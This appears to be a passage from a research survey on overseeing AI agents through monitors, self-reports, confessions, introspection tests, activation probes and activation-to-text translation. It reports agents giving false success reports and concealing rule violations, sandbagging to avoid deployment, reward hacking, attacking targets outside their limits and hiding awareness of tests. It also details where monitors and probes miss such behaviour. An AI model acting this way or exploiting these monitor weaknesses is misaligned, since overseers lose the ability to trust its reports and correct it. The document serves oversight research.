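The surrounding program can extend the lead time by holding the request until the monitor has finished and passing flagged requests to a person. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers could block a flagged response, replace it with a safer action or review it in more depth. OpenAI monitors its internal use of Astra with a system that alerts staff who can stop the work.

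If the model writes nothing before it acts, a monitor gets no warning before the request and must judge the request alone. That may be enough for a command that would wipe a database, since OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can catch many highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning. Seeing only the request is much less useful when an agent deliberately does poor work, because its actions may look like honest mistakes.

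Even detailed reasoning may leave the next action uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges with limits on what it could attack. In a subset of runs that were more likely to lead to violations, Astra considered those limits in its reasoning every time but still often attacked targets outside them. A monitor that flagged every mention of the limits would have raised an alarm in all of these runs, including any in which Astra kept to them. Waiting until Astra decided on an attack would have reduced false alarms but left less time to stop it.

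Guan and colleagues' monitors judge completed runs, so in a task with many steps they may use reasoning that the agent wrote after the harmful action. The monitors' scores therefore don't measure how often a warning would come in time to prevent that action.

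## Asking the agent: plan statements, confessions and introspection

A supervisor can ask a language-model agent what it is doing. The model writes its answer for a reader, so it is shorter and easier to follow than a chain of thought. But if training has rewarded the model for answers that people like, it may give an account that sounds good but isn't true.

Suppose an agent is clearing space on a company's server. When someone asks what it is doing, it replies, "I checked that the old backups are duplicates. I'll delete them next, because the disk is nearly full." In this reply, the agent makes three claims, about what it did, what it will do and why, and the truth of each depends on a different fact.

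| Claim | What would make it true | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| It checked the backups | It ran a check that covered those backups and found duplicates | The log |
| It will delete them next | Its next action deletes them | The next tool request |
| It is doing so because the disk is nearly full | Roughly, with plenty of space it would have chosen differently | No single record |

### Accounts of finished work

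An agent's claims about what it has done are often wrong, but a reader with the log can usually check them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same missing-table errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user challenged the claim, and found that the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

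Yang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra the reports, the records and a guide to the common errors. The model distinguished faithful from unfaithful reporting with a macro-F1 score of 93.06%, about 13 percentage points higher than when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. F1 falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms, and macro-F1 averages it over both classes.

A supervisor would have less to check if agents volunteered their own violations. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as releasing a payment that lacked a second signature. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so an agent that kept the rule had to stop and report that the task was unfinished. Lee and colleagues had another model sort the final reports that followed 178 violations:

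| Final report | Number |
|---|---|
| Disclosed the violation | 67 |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Falsely claimed to have followed the rule | 60 |
| Left the violation out | 2 |

All 178 came from tasks on which the model broke the rule only when the software prompted it to keep going until it had finished, so the proportions could differ elsewhere. In 87 of the 98 cases where the rule was in an internal document, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the false reports. The models that broke rules most often also tended to disclose their violations least. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, published an unapproved status update to 6,412 email subscribers and then reported that it was still a draft.

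### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train this kind of disclosure. After the model answers, a system message asks for a confession. The model must list the instructions its answer should have followed, state whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore admit it without losing any reward it got for cheating.

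OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is a share of all cases, including those where the model broke no instruction. If it had broken instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

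The judge of the confessions can make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the reward. If the judge accepts a false denial half the time but accepts an honest admission, with evidence, 80% of the time, admitting a violation earns more reward on average than denying it, even though the judge is easy to fool.

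OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more honest during training, until the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the claim in its title is probably true today but doubts that it will stay true for long. An admission is easy to verify because it shows the judge where to look, but a report that everything is fine is as hard to verify as the original work. A model that could predict which false statements would go unnoticed would have little reason to be honest. This objection seems right about reports that everything is fine, and a supervisor should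 give them much less weight than admissions.

Most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. A later result from Barak and colleagues bears more directly on motives. In one test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse after training. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases, in which the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

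Confessions also cover only what someone thought to ask about. Because they come after the answer, a supervisor can use them to avoid building on bad work but not to prevent it.

### How a model explained a sum

The clearest example of a wrong explanation comes from simple addition, where a model has no reason to hide its method. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it incorrectly described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

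Its activations instead showed two paths through the network. One estimated the answer at about 92, while the other worked out that it must end in 5 because the numbers being added ended in 6 and 9. The two paths then combined to give 95.

To find these paths, the researchers broke the activations down into simpler patterns and traced which ones contributed to the answer. They worked out what each pattern responded to by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One pattern was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The same pattern was also active when the model was predicting the year in a journal citation. To test whether it affected the output, the researchers replaced it with the pattern for 9 and 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

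The method captures only part of what the network computes, so it can't rule out carrying. But the model's explanation leaves out at least the rough estimate.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to add by having to produce correct answers. Neither process required the explanation to match the method. The same could be true when an agent explains why it deleted a file, but in that case the supervisor has no textbook method to compare with the activations.

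### Asking about an inserted thought

Nobody can mark a model's answer about its internal state without knowing what the state was. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by creating the state. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result, v, is a list of numbers that roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then added it to the activations h at one layer while the model answered a question:

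h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers might insert a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report an inserted thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The report had to come first because the model could otherwise notice that it was writing about dust and infer that a thought had been inserted.

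Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was inserted at the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models reported detecting a thought in 100 trials with no inserted concept. The inserted concepts did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. In one failed trial, where the inserted concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then wrote that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

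Later experiments suggest that noticing a disturbance and identifying it are separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two large open-weight models, again with no false positives. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected an insertion in 53.9% of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than about 14% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

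Even the detection may be less specific than it looks. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported inserted thoughts in these trials too. They could not tell the two kinds of trial apart even when the prompt offered "manipulated text" as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual.

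In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), a model read nine sentences and had to identify the one whose internal representation the researchers had disturbed. The finished model was right 89.6% of the time, but a simple probe did better, at 99.1%. The probe was also well above chance on an untrained network. A disturbance like this leaves such an obvious trace that reporting it correctly is little evidence that a model could report its reasons for a decision.

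What a model says about its state also depends on what it was trained to say. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, weakened the part of Gemma 3 27B's activations associated with refusing requests. Its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% just by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. In both cases, the model had answered "no" while its activations carried evidence for "yes". A supervisor who gets a "no" can't tell whether the state is absent or the model has learned to deny such states.

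### Training reports against known facts

These results support the worry that if people reward agents for explanations they find convincing, training will make the explanations more convincing, whether or not they become more accurate. In the hint experiments, models that followed a clue often didn't mention it, so the reasons a model gives can already leave out what caused its answer.

The main reply is that developers can train a model to report accurately by checking its reports against facts they already know. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) did this with lies. According to Chaurasia, Tan and Li, who studied the technique further, each training conversation starts with a factual question, which the model answers falsely half the time, and the model then has to say whether it lied. Li et al. found that questioning the trained models revealed hidden objectives with an F1 score of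 0.98, compared with zero for a model without this training, which lied. However, the trained models also made more factual mistakes.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) applies the same idea to habits. The researchers trained many copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. They then trained a single add-on that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour, and tested it on copies left out of that training.

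A model's report about its internal state can be accurate without depending on that state. The model might learn to describe the state from clues in the prompt that usually accompany it, and the report would be wrong when the clues didn't match the state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this causal bypass and proposes changing the internal signal during training, so that only a report that depends on the signal stays correct.

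The reply is convincing for facts that developers can plant or record. It is weaker for objectives that an agent acquired in ordinary training, because nobody has a correct answer to train on. Developers have to hope that honesty about planted objectives carries over to these, and if it doesn't, a false report may look just like a true one.

### Why the next step is easier to check than the motive

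The agent on the company's server said it would delete the old backups next because the disk was full. Its next tool request would show within seconds whether it did. To check whether the full disk was the reason, someone would have to run copies of the agent with more free space and see whether they still deleted the backups. Even that might not settle it, because the agent could have had two reasons, either of which was enough.

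If an agent takes 10,000 steps a day and announces each one, a program can mark 10,000 statements a day as right or wrong. Developers can use the marked statements to measure how reliable the agent's announcements are, or to train it to make better ones. They get no marked examples of the agent's motives from the same work.

Some evidence also suggests that models are well placed to predict their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were better than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that the model could have done this by simulating its own response, without any insight into its internal states. A supervisor who only wants the forecast does not need the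 model to have that insight.

Plans that cover many steps are harder to check because a sensible agent revises them. The scoring guide in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) therefore compares an agent's actions with its latest revised plan and ignores retries. It counts a step as done only if the agent's actions or their results show it, not if the agent only mentions it in its reasoning. Agents also stray from plans without saying so. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (*From Plan to Action*, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which coding agents worked under different versions of a plan, and found that periodic reminders of the plan could reduce violations.

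A statement also has to be specific enough to turn out false. "I'll fix the failing test" could mean repairing the program or deleting the test. If the agent must instead name the tool and the file, ordinary software can compare the statement with the agent's actual tool call and hold the call when they differ. The comparison won't catch a harmful step that the agent announces truthfully, so a person or a monitor still has to judge the step itself.

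## Detecting plans and intentions in a network's activations

An agent can leave something out of its report or chain of thought, but whatever determines its next action must pass through the network's activations. These activations are unlabelled, but developers can train a probe afterwards to detect one chosen property, such as whether the agent is about to delete a file.

### How a linear probe works

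The simplest probe is linear. It takes the activations h at one point in the network, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

To train it, researchers run the network on examples where they know whether the property is present and record the activations. They then adjust w and b, leaving the network unchanged, until p is high for examples with the property and low for the rest.

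Suppose a layer has only two activations. They average (3, 1) just before the agent deletes a file and (1, 2) before its other steps. A quick way to get the weights is to subtract the second average from the first, which gives w = (2, −1). The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1.5), should score zero, so b = −2.5. If the activations on a new step are (3, 2), the total is 6 − 2 − 2.5 = 1.5 and p is 0.82. If they are (2, 3), the total is −1.5 and p is 0.18.

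Developers usually treat the probe's score as a ranking, not as the probability that the agent will delete a file. A score of 0.82 might correspond to an 82% chance of deletion in training examples, if half of them were deletions. But a working agent might delete a file on only one step in 1,000, and the same evidence would then imply a chance of about 0.45%. Developers therefore run the probe on harmless examples and set a threshold that flags only a small share of them.

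A probe can also do well by computing the answer itself from information about the input. To check, researchers train an identical probe on the raw input, or on the activations of a network with random weights, and see how much worse it does.

### A plan on a Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The network has no planning module, that is, no part of the program that simulates the game or searches through possible moves. It learned from rewards alone over 250 million steps of play, and it solves 97.3% of new levels.

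Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates these numbers three times before each move, in steps called ticks. Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned, it would do so square by square. They trained one probe to read the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another to read the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Each probe had five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never. The labels were easy to get because the researchers could let the agent finish a game and then check what it had done.

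The table gives the F1 scores for the four directions, using the middle layer. The comparison probes took the contents of the board as input instead of the activations.

| Prediction | What the probe saw | Using activations | Using the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | One square | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 3 × 3 squares | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Next push of a box | One square | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
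| Next push of a box | 3 × 3 squares | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |

Access to the neighbouring squares helped the comparison probes a lot but the activation probes only a little, so the network seems to store its prediction for each square mostly at that square.

The predictions look like a plan when drawn as arrows across the whole board, with connected paths from boxes to targets. The plan also changes as the network computes. In one level, the arrows at first showed a box going down a corridor to a nearby target, which would have shut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, they changed to a longer route that kept the corridor open. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted what it later did more accurately.

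They then edited the plan. To make the network represent answer k at a square, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the activations g at that square:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and without intervention it took the short one. They then edited the agent's activations to mark the short route "never" and to place an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Edits to the last layer succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random weights of similar size. In another 200 levels, where the choice was between two routes for a box, the success rates were 80.6% and 4.1%. Edits to the first layer worked less well for boxes, succeeding 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random weights.

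*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a Sokoban network of this general kind builds its plan. Some of its activations represent pushing a box in a particular direction. The weights between them extend a route forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

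The arrows don't tell a supervisor when the agent will make each move, so they may show several paths without showing which it will take first. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes that took the board as input.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already measured how much an agent's internals help with that kind of forecast. A forecast counted as correct only if it got all of the next five Sokoban moves right. For MuZero, an agent that searches through simulated moves, access to the search raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. For an agent with the same kind of network as the one Bush and colleagues studied, access to the activations improved accuracy only moderately, and it didn't help predict whether the agent would step on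 a randomly chosen empty square that had been marked. Chung and colleagues suggest that the network may not have represented the marked square because the mark had no effect on the reward.

### Whether the agent uses the signal

Without the editing experiment, the Sokoban arrows could have been a by-product that the agent did not use. In the example with two activations, suppose the agent deletes a file whenever the first number is above 2 and never uses the second. The second number still tends to be lower before deletions, so a probe that read only that number would predict them better than chance. But changing that number would not change what the agent did. The probe would also stop working if the two numbers were no longer correlated, for instance because the agent had moved to a different kind of task.

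The CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward was a real example of a misleading signal. It peaked just before a wall that the agent then ran through. A causal test avoids this mistake by changing the signal and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The test needs a control, since random edits to the Sokoban network also produced the long route fairly often. Bush and colleagues also found that edits failed if they were too weak to alter the plan or strong enough to push the activations outside their normal range.

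Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used a different causal test on Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a search program, but they studied the network alone, which processes a position once and rates every legal move. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, and looked for signs of the move it would make after the opponent's reply.

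For each puzzle, researchers made a second position with one small change, such as an extra piece, that greatly affected which move the chess network Leela chose. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the changed position. If this made the choice of move worse, the network must have been using something stored at that square. Replacing the tenth-layer activations at the square where Leela would move a piece on its following turn lowered the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The average reduction was 0.55 for the most influential other square in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the square where the current move lands.

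A probe also predicted that later landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. These results come from positions that had a single best line of play and in which Leela found the right move. A supervisor can't select such positions in advance. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network compares several lines, as the Sokoban agent seems to do when it abandons one route for another.

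A causal signal is also useful because it gives a supervisor something to change. The edits to the Sokoban plan were a form of directability, because they redirected the agent without retraining it or changing its task. Such edits are demanding, though, since the researchers had to know what each one meant before they made it.

### Probes for deception

For language models, most work of this kind has looked for a single warning sign instead of a plan. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a deception probe that many later researchers have copied. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe and rebuild it in *Did you lie?*. The training examples pair factual statements with instructions telling the model to be honest or deceptive. The researchers cut off the last few words of each statement and train a linear probe on the activations at the end of the remaining text. To judge a new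 reply, they average the probe's score over all its tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary replies.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at that false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies each reply by the average of its token scores. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

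Cooney and colleagues then tested the design on models they had trained to hide something. One model treated the user as a woman, using feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. They measured the probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe's median was 0.85 on models instructed to lie and 0.52 on the models trained to hide something.

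The probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe therefore still tended to rank lies higher, but the threshold set on ordinary replies no longer separated them from honest answers. A second kind of probe did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. It read the activations at the yes or no after the model was asked "did you lie in the last message?" A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but the comparison favours that model because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

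A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%.

In that test, Gemini produced the runs, and the researchers fed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to get activations for the probe. The result shows that a model reading the record represents something related to falsification. Because the activations weren't Gemini's, the result can't show that the probe found an intention inside Gemini that Gemini's text did not reveal.

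### What probes cost in daily use

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes look for a property of the user's request, which is easier to define than an agent's intention, but they have had to work on real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Very long prompts were the main difficulty. Suppose ten consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 9,990 tokens in a prompt score −1. The average is about −0.99, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt would not flag it. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe passes the activations through a small network, takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, and keeps the highest result, which in this example would be 5. The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over the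 prompt and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor.

| | Averaging linear probe | Ten-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that a model had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
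| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The ten-token probe performs about as well as the language model overall and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

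The probe takes so little compute that a developer can check every step of every run, which is rarely practical with a language model as the monitor. But it missed over a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns. Agents usually work over many turns, so this weakness could matter more for supervising them than for screening requests.

### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by copying the answer key. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reported reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open-weight models and three common tests for agents (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). It counts a wide range of behaviour as hacking, including reproducing a solution from memory when the instructions ask for original work.

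As in the example with two numbers, Goodfire found its signal by subtracting average activations, here computed on simple code samples written for the purpose. To see what the signal represented, Goodfire looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. According to Goodfire, the resulting probes detect hacks that monitors reading the chain of thought miss, and they also work well on data they were not trained on.

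The internet passages are good evidence that the signal represents something like gaming a measure. They also show that the signal can be active when the model is only reading about cheating. An agent whose job is to look for cheating in other agents' work might activate it constantly.

Other researchers report results for smaller models in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), which used models from three families trained on different amounts of reward-hacking data. Where the training included any such data, the monitor's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the scores measure how far the monitor agreed with GPT-4o's reading of the answers.

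False alarms are less of a problem in detecting reward hacks than in searching for rare sabotage, because hacks are common. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a probe based on Kramár and colleagues' work, with a threshold that flags 5% of the harmless examples used to set it. If 500 of 1,000 training runs were hacks, a probe that caught 80% of them and flagged 5% of the rest would raise 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones.

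A signal that appears before the agent starts to cheat would give more warning. *Breaking Bad* (2026) builds one from activations that represent a task going badly, without using any examples of hacking. The paper then strengthens or weakens the signal to test its effect, and concludes that the signal drives reward hacking. A supervisor who saw it rise could check whether the task was impossible before the agent looked for a way around it. But the signal would not show what the agent was going to do next, which might just be to ask for help.

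### Choosing the property and finding the labels

These probes detect only properties that someone thought to look for. Bush and colleagues had a good idea of what a Sokoban plan might contain, but one of their guesses, that the agent stores a timed list of moves, was wrong. A language-model agent's possible plans are far more varied. Even excellent probes for deception and reward hacking would not alert a supervisor that the agent had misunderstood its instructions and was about to delete the wrong folder.

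Intentions are also hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding by reflex, without aiming to mislead her.

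Telling a model to lie doesn't prove that its false statements are lies, because it may be playing a character. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, in which case its false statement is sincere. Cooney and colleagues add that the problem is partly circular, because proving that a model is lying requires researchers to show that it believes something else, and to show this they already need some way of detecting the lie. Their test cases therefore leave out any model whose hidden beliefs nobody can find.

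Future actions are much easier to label than intentions, because nobody has to decide what the agent intended. The Sokoban labels came from what the agent did next, and developers could label a software agent's logs the same way, marking each step by whether the agent deleted a file within the next five steps. However, this approach needs enough recorded examples of an action to learn from, and the most harmful actions are likely to be the rarest.

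Even with good labels, a probe may fail in situations unlike its training data. The averaging probe failed on long prompts, and the deception probe failed on models trained to hide something. Some architectures also lose the readable signal.

### Early warnings about one thing

Probes give good lead time. A probe can read the Sokoban agent's plan before its first move, and Gemini's probes can classify a request before the model answers it. The original deception probe is slower because it averages over the whole message, but its score is ready as soon as the agent finishes writing. If the surrounding program holds each tool request until then, the warning comes before the action. How much time a person has to respond depends on how the alert reaches them.

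A supervisor can't tell from a high deception score which statement is false or what the agent will do next, so someone still has to read the log or the chain of thought. Adding probes helps only up to a point, because false alarms accumulate. If 20 probes each flag 1% of harmless steps and their errors are unrelated, together they will flag about 18% of those steps.

The Sokoban probes avoid this problem because the game is so small. The same probe works on all 64 squares, and five answers per square cover everything that can happen to a box there. A software agent works with files, websites and other people's instructions, and nobody has defined a comparable set of locations and outcomes for a probe to cover.

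## Translating activations into sentences

A probe can detect only a property that someone chose in advance. Researchers have therefore tried to translate activations into ordinary sentences, so readers can see what a network encodes without choosing a property first.

The sparse autoencoder, an older tool for open-ended searching, is a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large fixed list. People still have to work out what each pattern means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the output of such tools as complex objects that trained researchers must interpret carefully.

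### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained two language models as a pair in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The verbaliser receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activations come from.

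If h is the list of activations, z is the description and r(z) is the reconstruction, the pair trains to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

The expression inside the average is the sum of the squared differences. For example, if the activations are (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.9), it is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then compare the loss with what they would get by ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation, h̄:

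fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives activations in place of a word, so training begins with examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this stage, the pairs scored about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage, the verbaliser writes descriptions, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from each, and training makes the descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor also keeps learning, and a penalty stops the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far from where it started.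 The finished pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why an accurate reconstruction can come from a false sentence

This training doesn't reward sentences for being true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the starting examples, the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished versions for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

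False details are a bigger problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser produced the false claim that it mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The claim could still help the reconstructor, because it points to the right subject. When the researchers deleted individual claims, removing true ones worsened the reconstruction most on average, followed by false ones on a related subject, then false ones on an unrelated subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

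Claims about the general theme of a passage were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers established this by comparing the claims with the passage. They have no such check for claims that the model suspects a trick, the kind a supervisor would most like to trust. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer something from the activations that the original model had not worked out.

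### What the translations revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the translations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. A probe probably wouldn't have led them to these examples, because they would have had to know what to test for.

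In another case, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the translations, it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. The translations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. Tracing the computation, as Anthropic had done with Claude's addition, confirmed that the model's own answer had more influence than the tool's.

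The researchers also tested a translation by editing it. When a prompt gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the translation at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They replaced the rabbit references with mouse ones, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The translation therefore captured something that influenced the next line, but the edit did not give the model a complete new plan.

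The audit also looked for cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. This matters because test results are misleading if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and could use this for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to do so. In one transcript, its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but a translation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

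To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and counted the response as test-aware if any translation clearly referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. Two of 50 real coding sessions also counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

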